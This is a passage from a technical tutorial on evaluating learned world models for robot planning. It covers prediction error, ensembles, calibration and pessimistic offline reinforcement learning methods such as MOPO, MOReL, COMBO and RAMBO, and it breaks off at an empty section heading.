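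Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that velocities usually have a larger scale than positions, so an unscaled squared error mostly reflects the velocity errors. Dividing each quantity's error by how much that quantity varies in the data corrects this.

It also helps to compare the model with a trivial predictor, such as one that assumes everything keeps moving at its current velocity. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA*, found that a released model of a robot arm handling a cube predicted less accurately than this trivial predictor. When they gave models the action from a different step, the error rose 29-fold on PushT, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, but only about twofold for the cube. A model whose error hardly rises makes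 little use of the action in its predictions, so it is little help in choosing actions.

Many current models predict only their own internal state, usually called the latent state, and never an image or a position. Their prediction error has no physical units, and it can shrink even as planning gets worse. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case involving LeWorldModel, a latent model trained from images. Without the training term that keeps its latent states spread out, its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, while planning got worse on every task. If nearly every image has the same latent state, the model has almost nothing to predict. Cheung and He train a separate decoder that turns latent states into physical positions, so they can state the error in physical units.

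Held-out episodes usually come from the same policy as the training data, so they have the same gaps. If none of the five recorded crossings of a shortcut ended in a fall, testing the model on a held-out crossing won't reveal the risk of falling.

### Objective mismatch

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether models with better one-step prediction scores also give better control. They used 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They computed each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data: runs by an expert controller, runs collected while an agent was learning, and samples spread over the whole space of states and actions. They then ran a planner with each model for 10 trials and recorded the average reward. The table gives the correlation between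 likelihood and reward, which would be 1 if likelihood predicted reward perfectly.

| Task | Expert runs | Runs during learning | Whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.59 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

For the cart, likelihood was a fair guide on the states a good controller visits but useless over the whole state space. For the half-cheetah, likelihood was least informative on the expert runs. In some trials the runner failed early and couldn't recover, and likelihood did little to predict these failures.

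Lambert and colleagues also took a cart model whose plans earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The plans from the two models looked alike except around a single step. Likelihood is averaged over all recorded steps, so an error at the one step that decides the outcome barely affects it.

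Recent tests on models that learn from images give similar results. Cheung and He trained LeWorldModel further on PushT and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94%. The error kept falling over the next four passes, but across the 15 models from three training runs its correlation with success was −0.010. Success barely varied among those models, and the test couldn't detect differences of less than about four percentage points. The extra accuracy therefore brought no measurable gain, but this doesn't show that accuracy never matters.

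*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.024 between validation loss and success across all its training runs. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), planning with the two most accurate of three models did worse than taking random actions when the goal was far away. The three models also used different numbers of past frames, which may explain some of the gap.

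In language agents, too, prediction accuracy can change substantially with little effect on task success. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared agents trained to predict the correct next observation with agents trained on mismatched observations. Across three settings, the mismatched training lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6% but changed first-attempt success by at most 2.75%.

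### Error over many steps

To test longer predictions, the engineer runs a rollout from a recorded state, using the recorded actions. The error after 1, 5, 20 and 50 steps shows how fast the rollout departs from the recording.

This test can distinguish models that look equally good over one step. Suppose one model always predicts a position 1 millimetre too far forward, while another is off by 1 millimetre in a random direction. After 100 steps, the first model's error is 10 centimetres and the second's is about 1 centimetre.

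A lower error over many steps still doesn't guarantee better planning. Lutter and colleagues trained models to minimise error over progressively longer rollouts. The error on half-second predictions kept falling as the rollouts grew, but the planner's reward began to drop on two of the tasks. Training on rollouts of three to five steps worked best, even though the planner looked more than 50 steps ahead.

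The recorded actions also limit what the test can find. They came from whoever collected the data, and a planner will choose different ones.

### Error on the actions the policy prefers

A more relevant test runs the current policy or planner in the model, repeats the same actions in the real environment, and compares the outcomes. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) deliberately tested bad policies this way. They trained policies inside learned models without any safeguard, selected those whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones, and replayed the imagined steps in the true simulator.

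Looking at the chosen plans can be enough to find gross errors. When Lutter and colleagues used a planner to control a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions that made the body float in the learned model. In another task, the model predicted that a ball would pass through the top of a cup.

In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, a score for rollout accuracy on states the planner could reach correlated better with success than the ordinary validation loss did, with rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.024 respectively.

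An engineer who can't run new trials can at least break down the held-out error by how much training data lies nearby. Cheung and He divided the PushT workspace into cells and counted the recorded block positions in each. The original model succeeded 80% of the time from starting positions in sparse cells, compared with 100% from those in dense cells. Its one-step error was also larger in sparse cells.

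Testing the actions a policy prefers covers only that policy, so the engineer has to repeat the test when the policy changes. It also can't find good actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out badly. If a plan might hurt someone, the engineer may not be able to run it, so the most important errors can go unmeasured.

### Predicted reward and cost on simulated states

A learned reward function can be accurate on real states but wrong on simulated ones, because a rollout may contain states that its actions would never produce in the real environment. Engineers can measure this error by comparing the reward predicted along a rollout with the reward the same actions earn in the environment. The direction of each error also matters, because a planner tends to choose actions whose reward is overestimated.

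*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on four simulated movement tasks, using the kind of recurrent model found in Dreamer agents. When the model received a real observation at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. When it ran for 50 steps on its own predictions, it systematically overestimated the reward. The rollouts tended to drift towards familiar states, which were often high-reward because the agent had learned to perform well.

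A model can also predict reward well while getting the dynamics wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five sizes of TD-MPC2, a released model, on a simulated running cheetah. Reward error was small at every size, between 0.03 and 0.09. But the models' error in predicting task quantities under given actions varied widely, and its rank correlation with the real return was −0.90. The largest model had nearly the best reward fit but the worst dynamics error, and its return collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that measuring reward error alone can miss a serious failure.

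The average error is even less useful for safety costs, because rare accidents barely affect it. The engineer needs the share of real collisions that the model predicted, and estimating that share requires enough recorded collisions or near misses.

### Ranking alternative actions

A planner chooses between actions from the same state, but recorded data normally contains only one action from each state. In a simulator, the engineer can return to the same state to try many actions and check whether the model ranks their outcomes correctly.

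Suppose three pushes really move a block 10, 12 and 14 centimetres, and the goal is to move it as far as possible. Model A predicts 15, 17 and 19, which ranks the pushes correctly despite an average squared error of 25. Model B predicts 12.5, 12 and 11.5. Its average squared error is only about 4.2, but it ranks the pushes in reverse order.

Model A's error is the same for every action, while Model B's error varies by action. Min and colleagues separated these two kinds of error for four families of models on four tasks, using 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences from each state. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the error that varied by action improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

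Shared errors can still do harm. If the goal were to stop the block at 14 centimetres, using Model A would lead to the first push, because its prediction of 15 is closest to the goal, but the block would stop at 10. In a separate test of LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

The test can also show which part of the system to repair. On Reacher, a task with a simulated two-joint arm, LeWorldModel's ranking of action sequences correlated at 0.464 with the true ranking. When Min and colleagues replaced its predicted outcomes with encodings of the real ones, the correlation rose to 0.975, so prediction errors had made the ranking worse. On a task with a cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with the real outcomes, so the part to repair was the score that compared outcomes with the goal.

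Vakalis tested how well models predict the size and direction of an action's effect. Three LeWorldModel checkpoints predicted how different five-step actions would change the cheetah's speed, and their predictions were worse than assuming the actions had no effect. The predicted overall change in the latent state pointed in roughly the right direction, so a general error score would not have revealed this problem. Five models of another type did better, but their predictions were still clearly imperfect.

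A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, so on hardware this test is only approximate. The result also depends on which actions the engineer compares. A model may rank good actions above terrible ones and still fail to distinguish among the best few, even though the final choice is among those.

### Fitting the model to what decisions depend on

One approach is to train the model to avoid the errors that matter most. Lambert and colleagues gave training examples less weight the further they were from an expert's path. With little data, this improved control of the cart. But the method needs the expert's path in advance, and models trained only on points very close to that path failed when the controller strayed from it.

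Value-aware learning uses the value function to decide which errors matter. With T and T̂ again the true and predicted transition probabilities, and V(s′) the value of the next state, the simplest form of the loss for an action a in state s is

[Σ T̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)]².

The difference inside the bracket is the one-step harm from the simulation lemma. There is no penalty for confusing two loading bays that are equally good for a delivery robot, but the penalty is large if one bay has a steep drop beside it and V reflects the danger.

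A model is value-equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and value functions if replacing the environment with the model leaves every one-step value calculation with them unchanged. MuZero, a game-playing system, takes a similar approach. It learns to predict rewards, values and its own move choices without reconstructing the board or screen.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters which parts of the state a model predicts wrongly. In their small grid world, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task. Across 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers. Planning with two models whose total errors were 0.151 and 0.152 succeeded in 97% and 37% of trials, respectively.

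The experiment's design favours this result, because the planner could read only the six relevant numbers and 48 of the models had artificial noise that Wang, Fan and Huang controlled. Still, it shows that total error can reveal little. They also tried and failed to estimate which numbers mattered using a learned model, so in practice the engineer may not know what to measure.

Training a model on task reward also doesn't ensure that it predicts the task's physical quantities well. In one of Vakalis's comparisons, LeWorldModel, which was trained without a task signal, had less than half the error of the reward-trained TD-MPC2. The two models took different kinds of input, so the gap may have other causes.

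A value-aware model can be unsafe because it can discard anything that doesn't affect its value function. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for delivering parcels. Its model can leave out whether a person is standing beside the path, as long as the person never delays a delivery. If the designer later adds a penalty for passing too close to people, the model can't predict that penalty, so the planner can't keep it low.

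Wang, Fan and Huang built a simple version of this problem. In one task, a colour bit in the state was irrelevant. In another, it determined which of two goals was correct, and the other goal was a hazard that ended the episode when entered. The models' ranking by planning success reversed between the tasks, although each model's total error stayed the same.

The designer can make the model preserve the value function for safety costs as well as the one for reward. The model then keeps the information needed to predict the listed costs, but it can still omit hazards that nobody listed. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes this as a general weakness of value-equivalent models. A model that also learns to predict observations uses capacity on irrelevant detail, but it is more likely to keep information that later turns out to be important.

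### Gaussian processes

Tests on recorded data can't cover every situation, so it would also help to have a measure of where the model's predictions are unreliable. PILCO's spread of curves, called a Gaussian process, provides one. Its main component is a similarity function k(x,x′), which is high when two inputs are close together and falls towards zero as they move apart.

For a new input x, the predicted mean and variance are

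mean = kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

variance = k(x,x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ.

Here y lists the recorded outcomes, K contains the similarities between all pairs of recorded inputs, kₓ those between x and each recorded input, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is one recorded input, k(x,x) = 1 and σ² = 0.01. If the new input's similarity to the recorded one is 0.95, the variance is 1 − 0.95²/1.01, or about 0.11. If the similarity is 0.1, the variance is about 0.99, almost as high as with no data.

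Once the similarity function and noise level are fixed, the variance depends only on where the data lies, not on the recorded outcomes. If the function treats wet and dry floors as similar, data from dry floors will lower the variance for wet ones.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen's PILCO carries its model's uncertainty through the whole rollout. At each step, it passes a bell curve over possible states through the model and fits a new bell curve to the result. It computes the policy's expected cost over the resulting spread of outcomes.

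According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2016), this procedure is limited because it treats the model's uncertainty as uncorrelated noise. If the model has the wrong value for friction, every prediction is off in the same direction. Treating that error as independent noise at each step lets errors partly cancel, as in the example with the 10-centimetre and 1-centimetre errors, so the predicted spread can be too narrow. Gaussian processes also work poorly with high-dimensional states, and common similarity functions assume smooth motion, so they are poorly suited to modelling a foot hitting the ground.

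### Ensembles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a method that trains five neural networks, each on a different random sample of the recorded steps, drawn with replacement. Each network i outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

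A single network's variance isn't enough, because training doesn't constrain it far from the data. Chua and colleagues note that it can take arbitrary values there. With B networks and an average prediction μ̄, the total predictive variance is

(1/B) Σ σᵢ² + (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average predicted randomness, and the second is the disagreement. Another common measure of disagreement is the largest gap between any two means, max |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

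Suppose five models predict how far a cart will roll along a table after each of two pushes, and each model gives a noise variance of 0.01.

| | Push A | Push B |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions (metres) | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 |
| Average prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average noise variance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance from disagreement | 0.0002 | 0.32 |
| Total variance | 0.0102 | 0.33 |
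| Largest gap between models | 0.04 | 1.6 |

A planner that uses only the average prediction rates the pushes equally. But if the table ends at 1.5 metres, one of the five models predicts that Push B will send the cart over the edge.

PETS takes this into account by simulating many copies of the current state, called particles, and assigning each to one of the networks. It scores a plan by its average reward over all the particles, so a fall predicted by one network lowers the score. In one version, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, so an error in that network's estimate of friction persists from step to step, as a real error would. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as one leading model-free method and 1/125 as much as another.

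Lutter and colleagues also found that ensembles earned more reward than single networks. The gain was usually modest for networks that output a single prediction, though the reward doubled on the ball-and-cup task. On the humanoid task, the planner still exploited the model even with an ensemble. PETS averages over the networks' predictions, so it can still choose a bad plan if most of them make the same error. Other methods lower the reward when the networks disagree or end the rollout when the disagreement becomes large.

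### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is useful for setting a safety margin only if the model is calibrated. This means, for example, that events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. For a continuous quantity such as distance, a fraction p of outcomes should fall below the model's p-quantile, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If a robot falls on 20% of its steps, a model that always predicts a 20% chance of falling is calibrated, but it can't identify the dangerous steps. The model also needs what forecasters call sharpness, which means giving probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows.

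Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correct the model's predicted probabilities after training. They set aside some data, count how often the outcome falls below each predicted quantile, and fit a curve R that converts the predicted probabilities into the observed frequencies. If only 70% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90% quantile, then R(0.9) = 0.7. If 90% fall below the predicted 97% quantile, the corrected model uses that quantile as its 90% quantile, which gives a wider margin.

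To measure calibration, the engineer chooses several probabilities pⱼ, finds the observed frequency p̂ⱼ for each, and adds up the squared differences (p̂ⱼ − pⱼ)². The engineer should compute this sum on a third set of data that was not used to fit the model or the correction.

Adding recalibration let Malik and colleagues match the best earlier performance on the half-cheetah with half as many samples. They also tested it on simpler problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and uses its uncertainty to decide which to explore. Average total reward rose from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest cover data, but hardly changed on two artificial problems that fitted the model's assumptions. These experiments measured reward, which improved partly because of better exploration, so they don't show how much recalibration reduces accidents.

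In 2025, researchers began to apply calibration to large video models. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) introduces S-QUBED, a method that estimates a video model's total uncertainty and separates it into epistemic uncertainty and randomness. On benchmark videos, the estimates were calibrated, and accuracy was lower where uncertainty was higher. These videos were generated from text, so the results don't show whether the estimates would stay calibrated for actions selected by a planner. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) studies calibrated uncertainty for controllable video generation, which is closer to what a robot planner needs.

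### When uncertainty estimates fail

A model can be calibrated on average but badly overconfident about the action the planner chooses. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of a fall at each of 1,000 recorded steps, and the robot falls 100 times. The model is calibrated on this data. But if 50 of the falls happened in 900 steps on dry floor and the other 50 in 100 steps on wet floor, the true risk on wet floor is 50%. If the wet route is shorter, the planner will take it. Recalibrating on the same 1,000 steps won't change the predictions, because 10% already matches the overall frequency of falls.

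Optimisation makes this worse by selecting plans for which the model is both wrong and confident. Lu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between ensemble variance and true prediction error. On the half-cheetah, it was 0.82 for data from policies the model hadn't trained on, but 0.60 for rollouts from policies that exploited the model. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, so the damage varies by task. Engineers should test both the predictions and the uncertainty estimate on the actions the planner selects.

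Disagreement also can't reveal an error that every member shares. If each prediction is the truth plus a shared error b plus an individual error eᵢ, then b cancels when the formula subtracts the average. Suppose the table in the cart example has a slope that none of the models represents, so Push A really sends the cart 1.6 metres and off the edge. The five predictions still agree to within 4 centimetres.

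Separately trained models can agree and still be wrong when the chosen type of model can't represent the environment. For example, five linear models of a falling pole, each fitted to plenty of data, will make nearly the same errors. More data will bring their predictions closer together but won't remove those errors.

Disagreement can also stop tracking error during long rollouts. Berger and colleagues started Dreamer-type models from unfamiliar states, where disagreement was high at first. As the rollouts drifted towards familiar latent states, disagreement fell to normal levels while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The five models made similar predictions about what usually happens in those familiar states, but the real body was in a different state.

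Disagreement tracks model error in some conditions. Vakalis tested five models that shared an image encoder and found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained on the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. The correlation was 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel, which are from other model families. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking slightly worse in both.

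Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested what happens when the physics changes. They trained three versions of DINO-WM on PushT. DINO-WM predicts the features a fixed image encoder extracts from each frame. On the normal floor, disagreement among the three versions ranked the error in the block's position reasonably well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps.

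They then made the floor slippery partway through a run, so the block kept sliding after a push. Position error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak replaced the model's two past frames with copies of the current one, removing all evidence of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. The models could make accurate predictions in training without that evidence, because on the training floor the block moved only while the pusher touched it. As a result, none of the three models used the information that would have shown the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak expect a more varied ensemble to have the same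 problem unless its members use the motion. The experiment covered one task and three lightly trained models, but the fully trained public version of DINO-WM did not use the motion either.

Comparing each prediction with the next real observation worked better. The difference between the two roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but the robot could compute it only after taking the step.

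## Training against a pessimistic version of the model

In offline reinforcement learning, the engineer has a fixed dataset and can't run further trials, so errors in the model go uncorrected while the policy trains. The usual defence is pessimism, which means judging each policy by a deliberately low estimate of its reward wherever the data leaves that reward uncertain.

In the shortcut example, the model's estimate of the shortcut's value was 10 after five crossings without a fall. But five such crossings could also happen if the risk of falling were high. If the probability of a fall is p, the chance of five crossings without one is (1−p)⁵, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.45, the 95% upper bound on p. At this bound the shortcut is worth 10 − 60 × 0.45, or about −17, so the robot takes the safe route, which is worth 8.

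Under the same rule, the shortcut is the better choice only when the upper bound on its fall probability is below one in 30, which takes 89 recorded crossings without a fall. With 20 shortcuts, the engineer needs all 20 bounds to hold at once, and a simple correction for this raises the number to 177 for any one shortcut.

If the real risk of a fall is 1%, the shortcut is worth 9.4, and a robot that avoids it out of caution gives up 1.4 on every trip. Even 89 recorded crossings might not be enough to make the robot take the shortcut, because at that risk there is a 59% chance that at least one ended in a fall.

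### The worst model that fits the data

The general version of this rule starts with a set U of models that are consistent with the data. It picks the policy

π̂ = arg max over π of [min over T̂ in U of J(π,T̂)],

where J(π,T̂) is the value of policy π in model T̂. Each policy gets the score it would earn in the worst model for it, and the best of these scores wins.

If the true environment is in U, no policy's worst-case score can exceed its real value. This holds for all policies at once, so the optimizer's curse can't make the chosen policy perform worse than its score. The rule also limits how much reward the agent can lose compared with the truly best policy. The chosen policy's worst-case score is at least as high as the best policy's, so the loss is at most the amount by which the rule underestimates the best policy, however much it underestimates other policies.

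Researchers call this problem a robust Markov decision process and usually credit it to two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

The worst case is difficult to compute. Suppose a robot's route crosses two bridges, and the wind blows all day from either the north or the south. A north wind gives a 20% risk of falling on the first bridge and none on the second, while a south wind does the reverse. Either way, the risk for the trip is 20%. Standard planning methods work backwards one step at a time, but the wind direction is the same at both bridges, so the worst wind can't be chosen for each bridge separately.

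*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that solving robust Markov decision processes is strongly NP-hard for general sets of models, even convex ones, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) gives a proof that turns each clause of a logic puzzle into a state. A fast solver for robust decision problems would therefore also solve the puzzle, for which no fast method is known.

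The usual way out is to assume that U is rectangular, which in the simplest case means that the worst outcome can be picked separately for every state and action. The planner can then work backwards with

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)].

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets, but that each step can still require too much computation in practice. Assuming rectangularity also makes the robot more cautious. On the two bridges, it allows a north wind at the first and a south wind at the second, so the robot plans for a 36% risk (1 − 0.8²) when the real risk is 20%.

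Some researchers tried a less cautious assumption, in which a few underlying factors vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for general sets of this kind, evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard, even with a single factor. This contradicts the original papers' claim that the assumption kept the problem tractable. Adding a limit on safety cost makes the rectangular case hard again too. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets such a limit under every model in the set.

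Methods for neural network models therefore approximate the worst case. Four of them, published between 2020 and 2022, show the main options.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong. Their argument starts from the one-step harm in the simulation lemma,

G(s,a) = Σ [T̂(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)] V(s′),

where V is the policy's real value function. Adding up this harm along simulated rollouts gives exactly the amount by which the model overestimates the policy:

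Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + …].

Here Ĵ is the value in the model and Gₜ is the harm at simulated step t. Nobody can compute G without knowing the real environment. But suppose u(s,a) is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, and c is the most harm that one unit of error can do. Then γG is never more than γcu. Training on the penalised reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), with λ = γc,

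gives every policy a score no higher than its real value.

The resulting guarantee is

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π,

where ε(π) is the discounted total of u along π's simulated rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the model may already underestimate π by λε(π), and the penalty takes off as much again. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

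The penalty in the theorem is very large at long horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and errors measured in total variation, c is 1/(1−γ), so λ is 99 at γ = 0.99. A model error of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from each step's reward, which is at most 1.

In practice, the engineer chooses MOPO's λ, and u is the largest noise level that any network in an ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues state that this estimate lacks theoretical guarantees. In the earlier cart example, all five models predicted the same noise for both pushes, so MOPO would penalise the pushes equally, even though the models' predictions for Push B differed by up to 1.6 metres.

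Real networks often predict more noise away from the training data, which makes the estimate better than this example suggests. When Lu and colleagues tested the estimate on policies that exploited the model, it tracked the true error nearly as well as ensemble variance did, with rank correlations of 0.58 for the half-cheetah and 0.73 for Hopper.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. On 12 datasets from the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d robots, MOPO averaged 36.7, while the same method without a penalty averaged 23.5.

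The penalty didn't always help. On Hopper data that mixed expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 23.7, against 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for a policy that simply copied the recorded actions. But MOPO could also perform much better than the behavior in its data. From recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run, it learned to jump, with a return of 4,017 under the jumping reward, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

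### Stopping where the model is unreliable

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any unknown pair sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Known pairs keep their usual rewards and the model's predictions.

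If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, a policy's score in this altered model can exceed its real value by at most

2γRα/(1−γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the starting state. This is the standard simulation lemma again, but α only has to cover the known pairs. It still has to be tiny for the bound to be useful at long horizons.

The agent can also lose reward when the best policy passes through unknown state-action pairs. This adds a loss of at most 2R/(1−γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the best policy first enters an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, possible values span a range of 200, so if the best policy first enters an unknown pair at step 300, the added loss is at most about 10. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case, because the dataset contains nothing about the states and actions the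 best policy needs.

The practical version replaces the guarantee with a threshold on the largest gap between the predictions of any two of four networks. In the cart example, a threshold of 0.5 metres would allow Push A, which has a gap of 0.04, and send Push B to HALT. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy pass briefly through states where the model is uncertain if the reward beyond them is large enough.

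A threshold is only as reliable as the measure it is applied to. Lu and colleagues used this gap to identify the 1% of simulated steps with the largest errors, and its average precision was 0.26. This means that, averaged over thresholds, about three-quarters of the steps it flagged were not in that 1%.

MOReL nevertheless averaged 64.4 on D4RL. In other tests, Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the learned model without HALT. These policies did well at first, but on three of four robots their real performance fell after a few hundred rounds of optimisation, as one would expect if they were exploiting the model. With HALT, real performance kept improving, and the score in the altered model never rose far above real performance.

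*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops rollouts where its model is unreliable, but gives no further reward instead of a large negative one. Whether this keeps the policy away from unreliable states depends on the task. If every remaining step would have a negative reward, such as a penalty for energy use, stopping early gives a higher total reward, and the policy could learn to enter those states.

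Neither MOPO nor MOReL would necessarily protect the robot at the shortcut. None of the five recorded crossings included a fall, so in an ensemble trained on random samples of them, every network that fits the recorded frequencies predicts zero risk, and the networks agree. The confidence bound gave a risk of 0.45 because it depended on the number of crossings, which ensemble disagreement doesn't measure directly.

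### Lowering values without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *COMBO* that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are too inaccurate to rely on. On two tasks that required behaviour unlike the data, they found that MOPO's estimate predicted the real error poorly. Lu and colleagues found a better match between estimate and error, but they compared rankings and used tasks closer to those in the data.

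COMBO leaves the model alone and changes the value function Q(s,a), which estimates the reward that follows an action. Training minimises

β (average Q on simulated data − average Q on recorded data) + ½ (average squared error in Q's one-step consistency).

The squared error makes Q agree with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using a mix of recorded and simulated steps. The β term lowers values on simulated data and raises them on recorded data. With a separate value for every state and action, each update amounts to the usual one minus

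β [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / m(s,a),

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in simulated rollouts, d how often it occurs in the recorded data, and m how often it occurs in the mix.

Suppose five of 100 recorded trips used the shortcut, and the policy now takes it on every simulated trip. With half the training data simulated, m is 0.525 for the shortcut, so its value falls by 0.95β/0.525, or about 1.8β. The safe route's value rises by 2β, and any β above about 0.53 makes the safe route look better. COMBO therefore guards against the danger that the ensembles miss. However, the penalty depends on the share of trips that use each route, not the number of trips. It would be the same if 5,000 of 100,000 recorded trips had used the shortcut, even though the engineer would then know the fall rate quite precisely.

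Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough β, COMBO's average value estimate at the start of the task is no higher than the real one. Estimates for individual states can still be too high. The necessary β depends on the model's error and the amount of data, so the engineer still needs to know roughly how wrong the model is to choose β.

COMBO had the best score on nine of the 12 D4RL datasets it was tested on. Its advantage was larger when the task differed from the recorded one. In one test, a robot arm had to learn to close a door from recordings in which only opening the door was rewarded. It succeeded 98% of the time with COMBO, 66% with MOPO and 43% with MOReL.

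### Training the model against the policy

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) returns to the robust formulation and searches directly for the worst model in a set U. This set contains every model whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset, is at most ξ. The average covers only recorded states and actions, so the models can differ freely everywhere else.

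RAMBO first fits a model to the data as usual. It then alternates between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to hurt the policy. The model's training loss is

λ V(π) − average log-likelihood of the recorded steps,

where V(π) is the policy's value in the model. Minimising it pushes the model towards bad outcomes for the policy, while the likelihood term keeps it close to the recorded data.

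Earlier work proved two guarantees for an exact solution to the robust problem. With high probability, the policy's worst-case score is no higher than its real value, and the policy is nearly as good as any other whose states and actions the data covers well. Both guarantees require the true environment to be among the models under consideration. RAMBO only approximates the solution, because it uses a fixed λ and takes small alternating steps.

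In the shortcut example, with five crossings in 100 trips, the model's loss is λ(10 − 60p) − 0.05 ln(1−p) while the policy takes the shortcut. If λ is below about 0.0008, the loss is lowest at p = 0, so the model has no pessimism. At λ = 0.0015, the loss is lowest at p = 0.44, which is about the same as the confidence bound. Once the policy abandons the shortcut, falls no longer lower the policy's value, so the likelihood term moves p back towards zero and the shortcut can again appear to be the better route.

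Rigter and colleagues compared the methods on the 12 movement datasets and on six datasets from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching the end of a maze. The table gives average scores. COMBO builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses no environment model.

| Method | Movement tasks | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, settings chosen by trial | 68.9 | 11.2 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 65.5 | 6.3 |
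| RAMBO without adversarial training | 57.9 | 7.6 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| COMBO | 64.1 | 22.9 |
| MOPO | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 64.0 | 50.6 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 25.1 | 20.0 |

On the movement tasks, adversarial training added 11 points, but RAMBO did fairly well without it, and on some datasets did best without it. Pessimism may also help for reasons related to rollout length rather than model error. In the mazes, every model-based method did far worse than CQL. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive and run into the walls, a failure that pessimism should prevent.

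### Choosing how pessimistic to be

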